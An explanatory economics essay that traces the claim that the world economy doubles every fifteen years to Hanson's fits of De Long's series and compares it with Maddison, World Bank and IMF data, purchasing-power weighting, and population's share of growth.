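# What the Fifteen-Year Doubling Time of the World Economy Reflects

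## What the fifteen-year figure is and where it comes from

The doubling time of the world economy is the number of years world output takes to double. World output is the inflation-adjusted sum of all countries' gross domestic product (the market value of what each country produces in a year). Writers on economic history and on artificial intelligence often put the modern doubling time at about fifteen years, compared with roughly nine hundred years in the farming era. They use the figure as a baseline for claims that AI will multiply the pace of growth.

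The usual source for the fifteen-year figure is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a four-sentence message to an online discussion list, Hanson (1998) described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate. He gave fifteen years as the doubling time of the current mode, which had by then lasted about a century. The working paper in which he derived the figure also gives a much shorter doubling time for the same mode, and he preferred the model that produced the shorter one.

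### Doubling times and growth rates

If output grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, measured in logarithms, then after *t* years it has multiplied by $e^{gt}$. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}$$

A fifteen-year doubling time therefore requires *g* = 0.0462, or year-on-year growth of about 4.7%. Growth one percentage point lower, at 3.7%, would lengthen the doubling time to nineteen years. At 3%, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 2% in about 35.

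World output is population times output per person, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Adding the reciprocals of their doubling times therefore gives the reciprocal of the doubling time of world output. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, cited rough trends of 70 years for a doubling of population and 35 years for a doubling of consumption per head. Since 1/70 + 1/35 = 3/70, total consumption on those trends doubles about every 23 years.

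### Growth accounting, and the frontier

Economists split output growth into its sources with a piece of bookkeeping that they call growth accounting. Robert Solow, an American economist, gave it its standard form in the 1950s:

$$g_Y = s_L\,g_L + s_K\,g_K + g_A$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_L$ that of labour and $g_K$ that of capital (machines, buildings, infrastructure). The weights $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the shares of national income that go to labour and to the owners of capital, and they sum to one. These shares can serve as weights if employers pay for each input roughly what one more unit of it adds to output. Wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, according to *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later popular essay by Hanson in IEEE Spectrum. The last term, $g_A$, is the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output growth that the measured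 inputs don't explain. It includes the effects of better technology and better organization, as well as any errors in measuring the other terms.

Take invented numbers for an economy that doubles every fifteen years. Its output grows by 4.6% a year in logarithms, its labour force by 1.5% and its capital stock by 4.5%. With weights of two-thirds and one-third, labour contributes 1.0 point and capital 1.5, which leaves 2.1 points for total factor productivity. Subtracting labour growth from both sides turns this into an equation for output per worker:

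$$g_Y - g_L = s_K\,(g_K - g_L) + g_A$$

The first term on the right is the contribution of capital deepening, the growth of capital per worker. In the example, output per worker grows by 3.1% a year, and capital deepening accounts for 1.0 percentage point of that.

Total factor productivity can rise for different reasons in different countries. Frontier economies are those with the highest productivity, in practice the United States and a few others. They can raise it further only by finding new methods or using existing ones better. Follower economies, which are less productive, can also adopt methods already in use elsewhere. When a follower's income per person grows faster than the frontier's, economists call the extra growth catch-up.

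The distinction matters because frontier growth is too slow to double output in fifteen years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put the average growth of American output per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year, which is a doubling every 41 years. Other countries have grown faster, but he noted that their faster growth looks transitional, as Japan's proved to be. On that conventional view, which he went on to challenge, world growth will settle this century at 2.5% a year or less, a doubling time of at least 28 years. A world economy that doubles every fifteen years is growing three percentage points a year faster than American output per person has on average. The difference has to come from population growth, catch-up growth or the way statisticians measure output.

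### The data behind the number

Hanson took his series from Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley who made some bold choices in building it. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of output per person. For 1820 to 1992 he took output per person from the economic historian Angus Maddison, measured in 1990 dollars with purchasing-power weights. These weights adjust for price differences between countries, so poorer economies count for more than they would at market exchange rates.

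For the time before 1820, De Long had almost no data except population figures. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when the world was richer, with each extra percentage point of yearly population growth corresponding to about $1,165 more output per person. He assumed the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate output per person from the population growth rate. His output figures for the farming and hunting eras are therefore calculated from population figures and provide no separate evidence about production.

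An adjustment for new goods affects the fifteen-year figure. Maddison valued past output at recent prices and did not account for people in 1800 being unable to buy a telephone or an antibiotic at any price. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in his day went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some models of growth, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of available goods, so he multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by a further factor of four. He wrote that he did this "somewhat arbitrarily", and he printed a second series without the adjustment, labelled "ex-Nordhaus" after William Nordhaus, the economist whose argument had persuaded him to make it.

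De Long spread the fourfold factor evenly over two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in every year. In his preferred series, which Hanson used, world output rose from $4.1 trillion in 1950 to $41.0 trillion in 2000, a doubling time of 15.0 years. In the ex-Nordhaus series it rose from $5.4 trillion to $38.3 trillion, a doubling time of 17.7 years. Almost three years of the gap between Hanson's figure and the longer doubling time in conventional statistics therefore come from a judgement about how much new goods are worth. That judgement may well be right in direction, since almost nobody would accept a present-day income if they could buy only what existed in 1800. But Hanson's figure and ordinary GDP figures measure different quantities.

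### Two fits to one series

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced De Long's oldest population figures, which came from a single 1960 source, with two newer estimates reaching back to two million B.C., giving him 54 data points. Roodman, in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, credits Hanson with being the first to study output over such a long span; earlier writers had studied population. Hanson's paper first appeared in September 1998, and the May 2000 version contains the two fits in full.

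In Hanson's simpler model, world output is a sum of exponentials, one for each growth mode. Each term doubles at its own fixed interval throughout the series. A fast-growing term can start out negligibly small and stay that way for a very long time before overtaking all the others. Hanson chose the terms that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He used four because three fit visibly much worse.

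His other model replaces the plain sum with a CES combination. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, a standard form in economics for combining two things that can partly stand in for each other:

$$C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

With *a* = 1 this is the ordinary sum. As *a* grows very large, output becomes that of the bigger mode, and the switch between modes is instantaneous. If *a* is below 1, the old and new modes complement each other, which makes the transition slow. If *a* is above 1, the new mode substitutes for the old. The model needs only three modes because the transitions no longer need their own term. In Hanson's results below, each mode is dated to when its term becomes the largest.

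| Mode | Sum of exponentials: doubling time | Largest from | CES combination: doubling time | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 B.C. | 909 years | 4856 B.C. |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fifteen-year figure is the bottom entry for the sum of exponentials. Hanson preferred the CES combination, partly because he could find no natural meaning for the sum's 58-year mode, which seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. The two models fit about equally well. They have the same number of free parameters, and the average error is 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES combination, which lowers the total squared error by 8.5%. Both fit far better than a single hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps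 rising with its level. Hanson's best hyperbola missed by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004.

The prehistoric data have almost no influence on the industrial entry. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message on an online discussion list, reproduces a table in which Hanson split the hunting era into two modes of 515,000 and 13,000 years. The last two rows of that table, 58 years from 1732 and 15 years from 1903, are nearly the same as in May 2000. De Long's series has sixteen dates from 1900 onward, eleven of them from 1950 onward, and those few points largely determine the modern rate.

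### How fifteen and 6.3 can both come out

In the CES combination, the economy's doubling time approaches a limit of 6.3 years over centuries, and fifteen years is roughly what it had reached on the way there. Hanson attributes the discrepancy to the world being "in the middle of a long slow transition."

The algebra makes the slowness concrete. The growth rate of a CES combination is a weighted average of the growth rates of its two modes:

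$$g_C = (1-w)\,g_x + w\,g_y, \qquad w = \frac{y^a}{x^a + y^a}$$

The weight *w* of the new mode starts near zero and approaches one. The ratio of the two weights, $w/(1-w)$, equals $(y/x)^a$, so it grows at *a* times the gap between the two growth rates. Industry, with a 6.3-year doubling time, grows about 11 percentage points a year faster than farming. Hanson estimates *a* at 0.094 for the industrial transition, so the ratio rises by only about 1% a year. With these parameters, the industrial mode had a weight of one-tenth around 1806, reached one-half in 2020 and will reach nine-tenths around 2234. If *a* were 1, as in a plain sum, the rise from one-tenth to nine-tenths would take about forty years.

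Working out the doubling time at particular dates from Hanson's parameters shows how closely the models agree over the period that the data cover:

| Year | Sum of exponentials | CES combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 26 years | 27 years |
| 1950 | 17 years | 19 years |
| 2000 | 15 years | 14 years |
| 2020 | 15 years | 12.5 years |
| Eventual limit | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Up to 2000 the columns differ by at most two years. They then diverge because the sum has already levelled off, while most of the CES combination's acceleration is still to come. Over a single century of data, growth with a slowly shortening doubling time looks much like growth that has just settled at a constant rate. The choice between a limit of 15 years and one of 6.3 therefore depends mainly on the mathematical form, because the observations barely distinguish them. Later data have not followed the CES column,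 as Roodman's count of one doubling between 2000 and 2019 indicates.

Hanson ran one check that separates the models. He refitted both using only the data up to 1900 and asked how much output would grow in the following century. The sum of exponentials predicted a factor of 35, close to the actual factor of 37 in De Long's series, while the CES combination predicted 22. The CES estimate of the industrial doubling time barely moved (6.4 years instead of 6.3), but it put the date of the switch around 2060 instead of 2020, and Hanson concluded that such models are less reliable on timing than on growth rates. The check favours the sum of exponentials, the model he liked less, but it is weaker than it looks because he had settled on four terms after seeing the whole twentieth century. A forecaster in 1900 would have had only a handful of industrial-era points from which to find a fifteen-year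 mode.

The CES modes are also hard to read as parts of the economy. If the industrial mode overtook the old one only in 2020, much of what anyone would call industry in 1950 or 1990 belonged to the "old" mode. Hanson conceded that the labels "farming" and "industry" therefore cannot be literal. The sum of exponentials is easier to picture. Its industrial term makes up about 0.3% of world output in 1750 and half or more after the early twentieth century. But it requires a 58-year mode that corresponds to nothing in particular.

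Hanson has used both readings in his popular writing. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes an essay in which Hanson says that output has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century, and that the transition is still under way toward "a real industry doubling time of about six years." In IEEE Spectrum he wrote of output "approaching a new steady doubling time of about 15 years," which is the result of the sum of exponentials. Other writers usually repeat the fifteen-year figure without mentioning either model, so readers can't tell whether it is a plateau or a point on a curve.

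In the abstract of the December 2000 revision, Hanson (2000) kept the two functional forms and the three modes of the CES combination, and wrote that each mode had enlarged world output by a factor of a few hundred and grown a hundred times faster than its predecessor. Those round numbers agree with the May tables, where output grew about 480-fold under hunting and 190-fold under farming. Hanson changed the speculated doubling time of a future mode from "weeks, not years" in May to "days, not years" in December, and added that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it. The abstract gives no doubling time for industry.

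### Scientific journals and the industrial mode

The industrial mode may have been a small, fast-growing part of the economy long before it showed up in the totals. Hanson looked for it among activities that had been doubling every 6 to 15 years when world output still took about a century to double. He found a candidate in *Little Science, Big Science*, a 1963 book by Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who had counted scientific publications. By Hanson's account of Price's figures, the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since about 1750, after a century in which journals and scientific societies doubled about every thirty years.

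Hanson had noticed the fifteen-year figure before he published anything about growth modes. In March 1998, in an exchange about measures of technical progress, he cited a chart in Price's book that showed journals doubling every fifteen years since about 1730 (Hanson 1998, *Re: Why growth may stay slow*). In June he sent his message giving fifteen years as the doubling time of the world economy.

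Hanson drew a conjecture from the match, though he said the evidence supported it "only weakly." In the farming economy, innovations spread as seeds and tools passed from neighbour to neighbour. The industrial mode might differ in creating and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists who write to one another about a subject wherever they live. Hanson suggested that the published paper is close to the basic unit of growth if the fifteen-year mode is right, and that the unit is some much broader measure of science-like activity if the 6.3-year mode is right.

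Price's doubling times are about 20 years for "important" discoveries, 15 for journals and 10 for American engineers, while Hanson's two models give 6.3 and 15 years for the economy. With several indicators and two targets, some match was likely even if the conjecture is false. The close match is between journals and the 15-year model, which Hanson did not prefer, and none of the indicators he listed doubles every six years. Price's figure for journals was also a range. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes him as saying that their number doubles "within a period of 10 to 15 years," and adds that Price knew such growth could not last.

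Journals could also have multiplied because a richer society can afford more scientists, which would make their growth before 1900 an early effect of industrialization and not a cause. Their lead of more than a century counts against that reading, though a small activity can grow quickly for a long time without affecting the wider economy. A count of journals is also little help in judging whether research is large and productive enough to account for a doubling of the world economy. Hanson himself later wrote in IEEE Spectrum that most of the small improvements that add up to growth come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories.

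## How long world output has taken to double since 1950

World output has doubled about every nineteen years on average since 1950. From 1950 to 1973 it doubled in slightly under fifteen years, and since then a doubling has usually taken twenty years or more.

Most of the evidence for the early decades comes from Maddison, whose income estimates De Long also used. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), he estimated world output at $5.3 trillion in 1950, $16.0 trillion in 1973 and $37.2 trillion in 2001, in 1990 dollars with purchasing-power weights. A World Bank series starts in 1960 and values every country's output at 2015 prices and market exchange rates. Worldometer, a statistics website, reprints it for each year from 1962 to 2023.

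The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes world growth for recent years using purchasing-power weights. *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026), a summary by the investment firm NCB Capital Markets, reports an IMF average of 3.7% a year for 2000–2019, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists later years. Each cell below gives average yearly growth and the doubling time it implies.

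| Period | Maddison (purchasing-power weights) | World Bank (market exchange rates) | IMF (purchasing-power weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 4.9%, 14.5 years | 5.3%, 13.4 years (from 1962) | – |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1%, 23 years (to 2001) | 3.1%, 23 years | – |
| 2000 to latest year | – | 2.9%, 24 years (to 2023) | 3.5%, 20 years (to 2025) |
| Whole span | 3.9%, 18 years (1950–2001) | 3.4%, 21 years (1962–2023) | – |

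Maddison's *The World Economy*, first published in 2001, had already given growth of 3.9% a year for 1950–1998, so the extra three years did not change the rate. At that rate output doubles in eighteen years, close to the 17.7 years in De Long's series without the allowance for new goods.

Extending Maddison's series from 2001 with the IMF's growth rates puts world output in 2025 at about sixteen times its 1950 level, or four doublings in 75 years. A steady fifteen-year doubling time would have produced five doublings and an economy twice as large. Based on average growth rates, the first doubling ended around 1964, the second in the early 1980s, the third around 2005 and the fourth around 2025.

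The boom before 1973 was unusually even across the world. In Maddison's 2003 tables, Japan grew by 9.3% a year, and every other major region grew by between 4.0% and 5.4%, including Africa, Latin America and the Soviet Union. After 1973, only Asia outside Japan grew faster than the world average of 3.1%. From 1913 to 1950, world output had grown by 1.8% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 38 years. In Maddison's data, the fifteen-year pace lasted for about a quarter of a century, with much slower growth before and after.

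The World Bank's yearly figures lead to the same conclusion. World output grew by 4.7% or more, the pace of a fifteen-year doubling, in nine of the twelve years from 1962 to 1973, but in only two of the fifty years from 1974 to 2023. Those two years, 1976 and 2021, were both rebounds from a bad year. After 1973, output grew fastest over five years from 2002 to 2007, when growth averaged 4.1% a year, a doubling time of seventeen years.

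Growth in the 2000s is higher when measured with purchasing-power weights. The IMF puts average growth at 3.7% over 2000–2019 and 3.3% over 2008–2017, which implies about 4.3% for 2000–2007. At that rate, output would double in sixteen or seventeen years. Those eight years are the only later period in which the fifteen-year figure nearly fits. From 2007 to 2025 the same IMF series grew by 3.2% a year, which gives a doubling time of 22 years.

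### Why purchasing-power weights raise the growth rate

Statisticians have to convert countries' output into one currency before adding it up. At market exchange rates, a haircut costs much less in a poor country than in a rich one, so the same haircut counts as less output in the poor country. With purchasing-power weights, the two haircuts count equally, which makes poorer economies a larger part of the world total.

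World growth is an average of the countries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of world output at the start of the year:

$$g_W = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

Here $s_i$ is country *i*'s share and $g_i$ is its growth rate. The choice of prices changes the shares but not each country's growth rate.

Suppose the world has two countries. Rich produces $60 trillion a year and grows by 2%. Poor produces $20 trillion at market exchange rates and grows by 5%. Prices in Poor are half those in Rich, so Poor's $20 trillion buys as much at home as $40 trillion would buy in Rich.

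| | Market exchange rates | Purchasing-power weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Rich | $60 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Output of Poor | $20 trillion | $40 trillion |
| Poor's share of the world | 25% | 40% |
| Rich adds in a year | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Poor adds in a year | $1.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| World growth | 2.2 / 80 = 2.75% | 3.2 / 100 = 3.2% |
| Doubling time | 26 years | 22 years |

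Both columns describe the same two economies, and world growth is higher in the right-hand column only because the faster-growing country has a larger weight. If Poor grew by 1% a year, purchasing-power weights would lower measured world growth from 1.75% to 1.6%. The weights would make no difference if both countries grew by 2%.

The shares also change over time. After twenty years at these rates, Poor would account for 54% of output at purchasing power, and world growth would have risen to 3.6% even though neither country was growing faster.

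The IMF publishes world growth both ways, and the gap between its figures is wider than in the example. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. Over 2008–2017, growth averaged 2.4% a year with market-rate weights and 3.3% with purchasing-power weights. Advanced economies grew by 1.3% a year in that decade, and emerging and developing economies by 5.0%. The 3.3% average implies a weight of about 54% for emerging and developing economies, while the 2.4% average implies only about 30%. Over 2007–2025, the doubling time is 22 years with purchasing-power weights and 28 years with market-rate weights.

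The weights mattered much less before 2000 because richer and poorer economies grew at more similar rates, which is why Maddison and the World Bank agree so closely for 1973–2000. In Maddison's tables, Western Europe, Japan, North America, Australia and New Zealand together grew by 4.8% a year in 1950–1973, and the rest of the world by 5.0%. In 1973–2001 the rates were 2.6% and 3.6%. Fast growth in Asia raised the poorer group's average, while much of the rest of that group did badly. Maddison (2001) counted 168 "faltering economies", with a third of the world's people, whose income per person fell by 0.2% a year between 1973 and 1998. In the IMF's figures for 2008–2017, which group countries a little differently, the gap in growth between poorer and richer economies had widened to 3.7 points.

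Market-rate series also differ from one another. For 2008–2017, world output grew by 2.7% a year in the World Bank's series and 2.4% in the IMF's. This is probably because the World Bank values every year's output at 2015 exchange rates, which gives China a larger weight in earlier years than the exchange rates of the time would.

Purchasing-power weights are better for measuring how many goods and services people produce and consume. Market rates are more informative about what countries can buy from each other, such as oil or computer chips. Hanson's figure uses Maddison's purchasing-power estimates, so the like-for-like comparison is with the purchasing-power column, which also gives shorter doubling times.

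### Benchmark prices

Purchasing-power weights come from a survey of prices in many countries, taken in what economists call a benchmark year. Maddison's benchmark was 1990, and he worked back from it using each country's own growth rates, so his 1950 figures combine countries using price differences from forty years later. He thought his 1990 comparison was the best available, except possibly for Eastern Europe and Africa. He worried more about whether recent prices could rank countries correctly in the distant past, since spending patterns and relative prices had changed so much.

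His successors have had to decide what to do when newer price surveys disagree with the old one. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison Project Database 2023*, extended his work to 2022 for 169 countries. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that the database uses 1990 prices up to 1990 and 2011 prices from 2011 onward, and adjusts the years in between to join the two smoothly. The database's growth figures for 1990 to 2011 can therefore include a correction for the difference between two price surveys, in addition to the growth each country's statisticians recorded. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, treat the choice of benchmark as central to any comparison of incomes over time, and analyse the biases of the 1990 benchmark, the 2011 benchmark and a method that uses several.

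A benchmark error has a limited effect on the world's doubling time, though. If China's true output had been 40% lower than Maddison's estimate in every year, world output would have doubled in 24 years instead of 23 at the 1973–2001 rate, and the 1950–1973 figure would still be 14.5 years. An error in a country's level appears at both ends of the period and mostly cancels, so it affects world growth only by changing that country's weight in the total.

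### Chinese and Soviet output

Errors in a country's growth rate don't cancel in this way. China is the largest case because its share of world output rose from 4.6% in 1973 to 12.3% in 2001, on Maddison's figures. According to Worldometer, China adopted the Soviet system of national accounts in 1956 and moved to the standard GDP system in steps between 1985 and 1992. The Soviet system counted physical goods and the services that helped produce them, such as freight transport. It left out most other services, including health care and education, so estimates of Chinese GDP for the earlier decades are partly reconstructions.

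Maddison estimated that China grew 6.7% a year from 1973 to 2001. If the true rate was two percentage points lower, world output took about 24.6 years to double in that period instead of 23, and if it was two points higher, about 21. Even errors that large, sustained for 28 years, don't bring the doubling time near fifteen years.

On Maddison's estimates, Soviet output tripled between 1950 and 1973. By 2001 the countries that had replaced the Soviet Union produced 11% less than it had in 1973, and their share of the world economy had fallen from 9.4% to 3.6%. Some of this was a real collapse, but some may reflect the difficulty of valuing goods in an economy where planners set the prices and buyers had little choice. If the 1973 figure included goods that people would never have bought at those prices, then part of the later fall corrected an overstatement, and the world economy grew somewhat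 faster after 1973 than the totals suggest.

Excluding the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, world output doubled in 14.5 years at its 1950–1973 rate, the same as with them included, and in 21 years at its 1973–2001 rate. The stagnation and collapse of those economies therefore account for about two years of the longer doubling time after 1973, and most of the slowdown happened elsewhere.

### Quality change

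Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, which is accurate only if it separates improvements in quality from inflation. When a new phone costs 10% more than last year's and is 10% better, its quality-adjusted price has not risen. If the index records the full 10% as inflation, it understates real growth. Entirely new kinds of products are harder to account for because they have no earlier price for comparison.

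Adding De Long's allowance for new goods, 0.7 percentage points a year, to Maddison's growth rates shortens the doubling time to 12.7 years for 1950–1973 and 18.7 years for 1973–2001. So even with this allowance, the fifteen years that Hanson took from De Long's series is an average of a faster period and a slower one. Adding the same allowance to the IMF's growth figures for 2007–2025 gives a doubling time of eighteen years.

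For world output to have grown fast enough over 2007–2025 to double in fifteen years, official figures would have to understate growth by about 1.5 points every year, twice De Long's allowance. Unmeasured free digital services could help explain the slowdown since 1950–1973 only if the total measurement error has grown since then. To account for the whole slowdown, the yearly error would have to be about 1.7 points larger now than it was then. Price indexes also had trouble capturing television, jet travel and antibiotics, which spread in the earlier period.

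### The latest estimates

Organizations also disagree about single years. The Conference Board, a business research group that also uses purchasing-power weights, puts world growth in 2024 at 3.2% in its *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025), which implies a doubling time of 22 years. The IMF's April 2026 figure for the same year is 3.4%, which implies just under 21 years. For 2025, the Conference Board forecast 3.0% and the IMF now estimates 3.5%, which imply doubling times of 23 and 20 years.

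The IMF forecasts that the world economy will grow 3.1% in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (October 2026). At that rate, world output would double in about 23 years. The IMF's economists say war in the Middle East has raised oil prices, but heavy investment in AI has offset much of the damage. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports the IMF's view that growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down oil reserves, switched suppliers and cut demand. If growth stayed at 2.5%, world output would double in 28 years.

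The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast from 3.0% in July to 3.1%, which shortens the implied doubling time by about nine months. The IMF (2026) cautions that its projections are less accurate than its figures for past years, though it prints both with the same number of decimals. Its April forecast for 2026 was 2.6% at market exchange rates, which would double world output in 27 years.

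## What population growth adds

Population growth accounts for nearly half of the growth in world output since the early 1960s. Worldometer's *Global GDP by Year* lists World Bank output figures beside United Nations population estimates. From 1962 to 2023, population grew by 1.56% a year and output per person by 1.79%, which add up to output growth of 3.35%. If population had stayed constant while output per person grew as it did, output would have taken 39 years to double instead of 21.

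The table splits growth by period, using logarithmic rates, which are slightly lower than the year-on-year rates given earlier. The last column shows how long the world economy would have taken to double if only output per person had grown.

| Period and source | Output | Population | Output per person | Population's share of growth | Doubling time | Doubling time without population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
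| 1950–1973, Maddison | 4.8% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 40% | 14 years | 24 years |
| 1973–2001, Maddison | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 54% | 23 years | 50 years |
| 1962–1973, World Bank | 5.2% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 40% | 13 years | 22 years |
| 1973–2000, World Bank | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 55% | 23 years | 51 years |
| 2000–2023, World Bank | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 41% | 24 years | 41 years |

Maddison's figures in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* divide growth between population and output per person in nearly the same proportions as the World Bank's where the periods overlap. During the post-war boom, when the world economy was growing fast enough to double about every fifteen years, output per person was on course to double only every 22 to 24 years. Population's share of growth rose after 1973 because growth in output per person more than halved, while population growth slowed only a little. World Bank data in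 FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* show that output per person rose 1.9% in 2024, which is still too slow to double it in fifteen years.

Purchasing-power weights raise measured output growth after 2000, so population growth accounts for a smaller share of it. The IMF's average for output growth is 3.5% a year for 2000–2025, while population grew by about 1.15% a year, using the 2025 population in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). Output per person therefore grew by 2.3% a year, enough to double in thirty years, and population growth accounts for a third of output growth.

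The split also varies greatly by region. In Maddison's tables, African output grew 2.9% a year from 1973 to 2001 and population grew 2.7%, so almost all the growth came from having more people. In Western Europe, output grew 2.2% a year and population only 0.3%.

### From people to hours of work

Population is only a proxy for labour, because children, pensioners and people without jobs count towards it too. A longer chain of factors separates them:

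$$Y = N \times \frac{W}{N} \times \frac{L}{W} \times \frac{H}{L} \times \frac{Y}{H}$$

Here *Y* is output, *N* is population, *W* the number of people of working age, *L* the number employed and *H* the total hours they work. The growth rates of the five factors add up to the growth rate of output. The working-age share, *W/N*, falls when a country has many births and rises about twenty years later as those children take jobs. Participation, *L/W*, rises when more women take paid work and falls when young people study for longer. Hours per worker, *H/L*, fall when people take longer holidays or move to part-time jobs.

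Manyika, Remes and Woetzel of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, found in *A productivity perspective on the future of growth* that world output grew by 3.8% a year over the fifty years from 1964 and employment by 1.8%, leaving 53% of growth to output per worker. Population grew by 1.6% a year over the same period, so the share of people in work rose by roughly 8%. Counting workers instead of people therefore raises the share of growth attributed to labour from 44% to 47%.

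Measuring labour in hours rather than workers would probably lower its share of growth again. Hours per worker have fallen in most rich countries since the 1960s, but figures for much of the poorer world are patchy because many people work on family farms. If average hours worldwide fell by about 7% over those fifty years, total hours grew as fast as population, and the simple split by population is right. If they fell by 15%, labour's share of growth drops to 39%. Any plausible change in hours moves the split by several percentage points but still leaves labour with a large part of growth.

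A larger uncertainty is how much output an extra worker adds. The simple split assumes that output rises in proportion to population, which requires capital to rise in proportion too. In growth accounting, labour has a weight of about two-thirds, so population growth of 1.56% adds only 1.04 percentage points to output growth if capital does not respond. Output would then have doubled in 30 years with a constant population, compared with 39 years on the simple split.

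### Medicine and the rise in population

World life expectancy rose from 46 years in 1950 to about 74 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). Much of the early gain came from drugs and insecticides that spread to poor countries within a few years of their discovery. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT, used this episode to measure how falling mortality affected population and income.

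Simply comparing countries can't settle the question, because higher incomes also improve health. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, therefore looked for changes in health that had little to do with a country's own economy. They collected death rates around 1940 from diseases such as tuberculosis, malaria and pneumonia, and the dates when remedies such as penicillin, streptomycin and the insecticide DDT became available worldwide. From these they calculated each country's "predicted mortality", which counts the 1940 deaths from each disease only until its remedy arrives. Predicted mortality fell sharply in India, Indonesia and the Philippines and very little in Western Europe or Australia. They then estimated how much life expectancy rose because of that fall, and related only this part of the rise to economic outcomes.

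In the main sample of 47 countries, the fall in predicted mortality accounts for about 10.5 years of the average 17-year gain in life expectancy between 1940 and 1980. This fall is unrelated to changes in life expectancy, population or income between 1900 and 1940, before the remedies existed, which makes it less likely that the countries that benefited were already following a different trend. The table shows the percentage change in each outcome for a 1% rise in life expectancy, with standard errors in brackets.

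| Outcome | 1940–1980 | 1940–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.67 (0.50) | 1.96 (0.53) |
| Total output | 0.32 (0.84) | 0.42 (0.52) |
| Output per person | −1.32 (0.56) | −1.51 (0.57) |
| Output per person of working age | −1.35 (0.63) | −1.62 (0.54) |

Population rose strongly, partly because more girls survived to have children. Total output rose much less, so income per person fell relative to countries that gained less from the new medicine. Income per person of working age fell by almost the same amount, so the larger number of children does not explain the fall.

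Acemoglu and Johnson explain the fall with a standard growth model. More people have to share the same land and machinery, so output per worker declines until investment catches up. If the capital stock does not change, the effect of life expectancy on income per person is

$$\pi = \alpha(\gamma + \eta) - (1-\alpha)\lambda$$

where $\alpha$ is labour's share of output, $\lambda$ is the response of population, and $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are the effects of better health on productivity and on workers' skills. They assumed that in poor farming countries labour, capital and land each had a share of one-third. With $\lambda$ at 1.7, crowding alone lowers income per person by 1.1% for each 1% rise in life expectancy. That is close to the estimated 1.3%, so it leaves no room for a gain in productivity. A land share of one-third is high, as they acknowledge, and they call the lack of a larger effect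 on total output "a potential puzzle".

Other economists dispute the result, arguing that countries that were already healthy in 1940 had better prospects for other reasons, and that the estimates reflect this head start rather than an effect of health improvements. Some later studies that control for life expectancy in 1940 still find that income per person fell, while others find no clear effect.

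The estimates imply that an extra 1% of population brought only about 0.2% more output. If that ratio held for the whole world since 1962, output would have doubled in about 23 years with a constant population, close to the 21 years it actually took. The top of the estimated range for total output would make it about 32 years. This extrapolation is rough, and comparisons between countries miss any benefit that a larger population brings to every country at once, such as the ideas of additional researchers. Even so, 39 years is best read as the upper end of a wide range.

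### High-yield crops

The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through poorer countries from the mid-1960s, came from organized research. Aid donors, including the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, paid for international breeding centres such as the International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960. In its early years, the institute's breeders made more than 2,500 crosses between rice varieties a year, compared with a few dozen a year in India's national programme around 1960.

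Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, measured the effect in two steps. They first compared yields of 16 crops before and after the centres released improved varieties. The control group was nine minor crops that breeders had largely ignored, such as buckwheat, quinoa and taro. Yields of the two groups had followed the same trend before the releases. Ten years after a release, yields of the improved crop were 9% higher relative to the others, and after forty years they were 75% higher.

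They then combined these gains with the mix of crops that each of 90 developing countries grew before the new varieties arrived. A country that already grew mostly wheat and rice stood to gain more than one that grew cassava and sorghum, whatever its government did later. On average, the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% by 2010, not counting the effects of farmers moving land or labour. From about 1975, income per person grew faster in countries with larger predicted gains, though it had not done so before.

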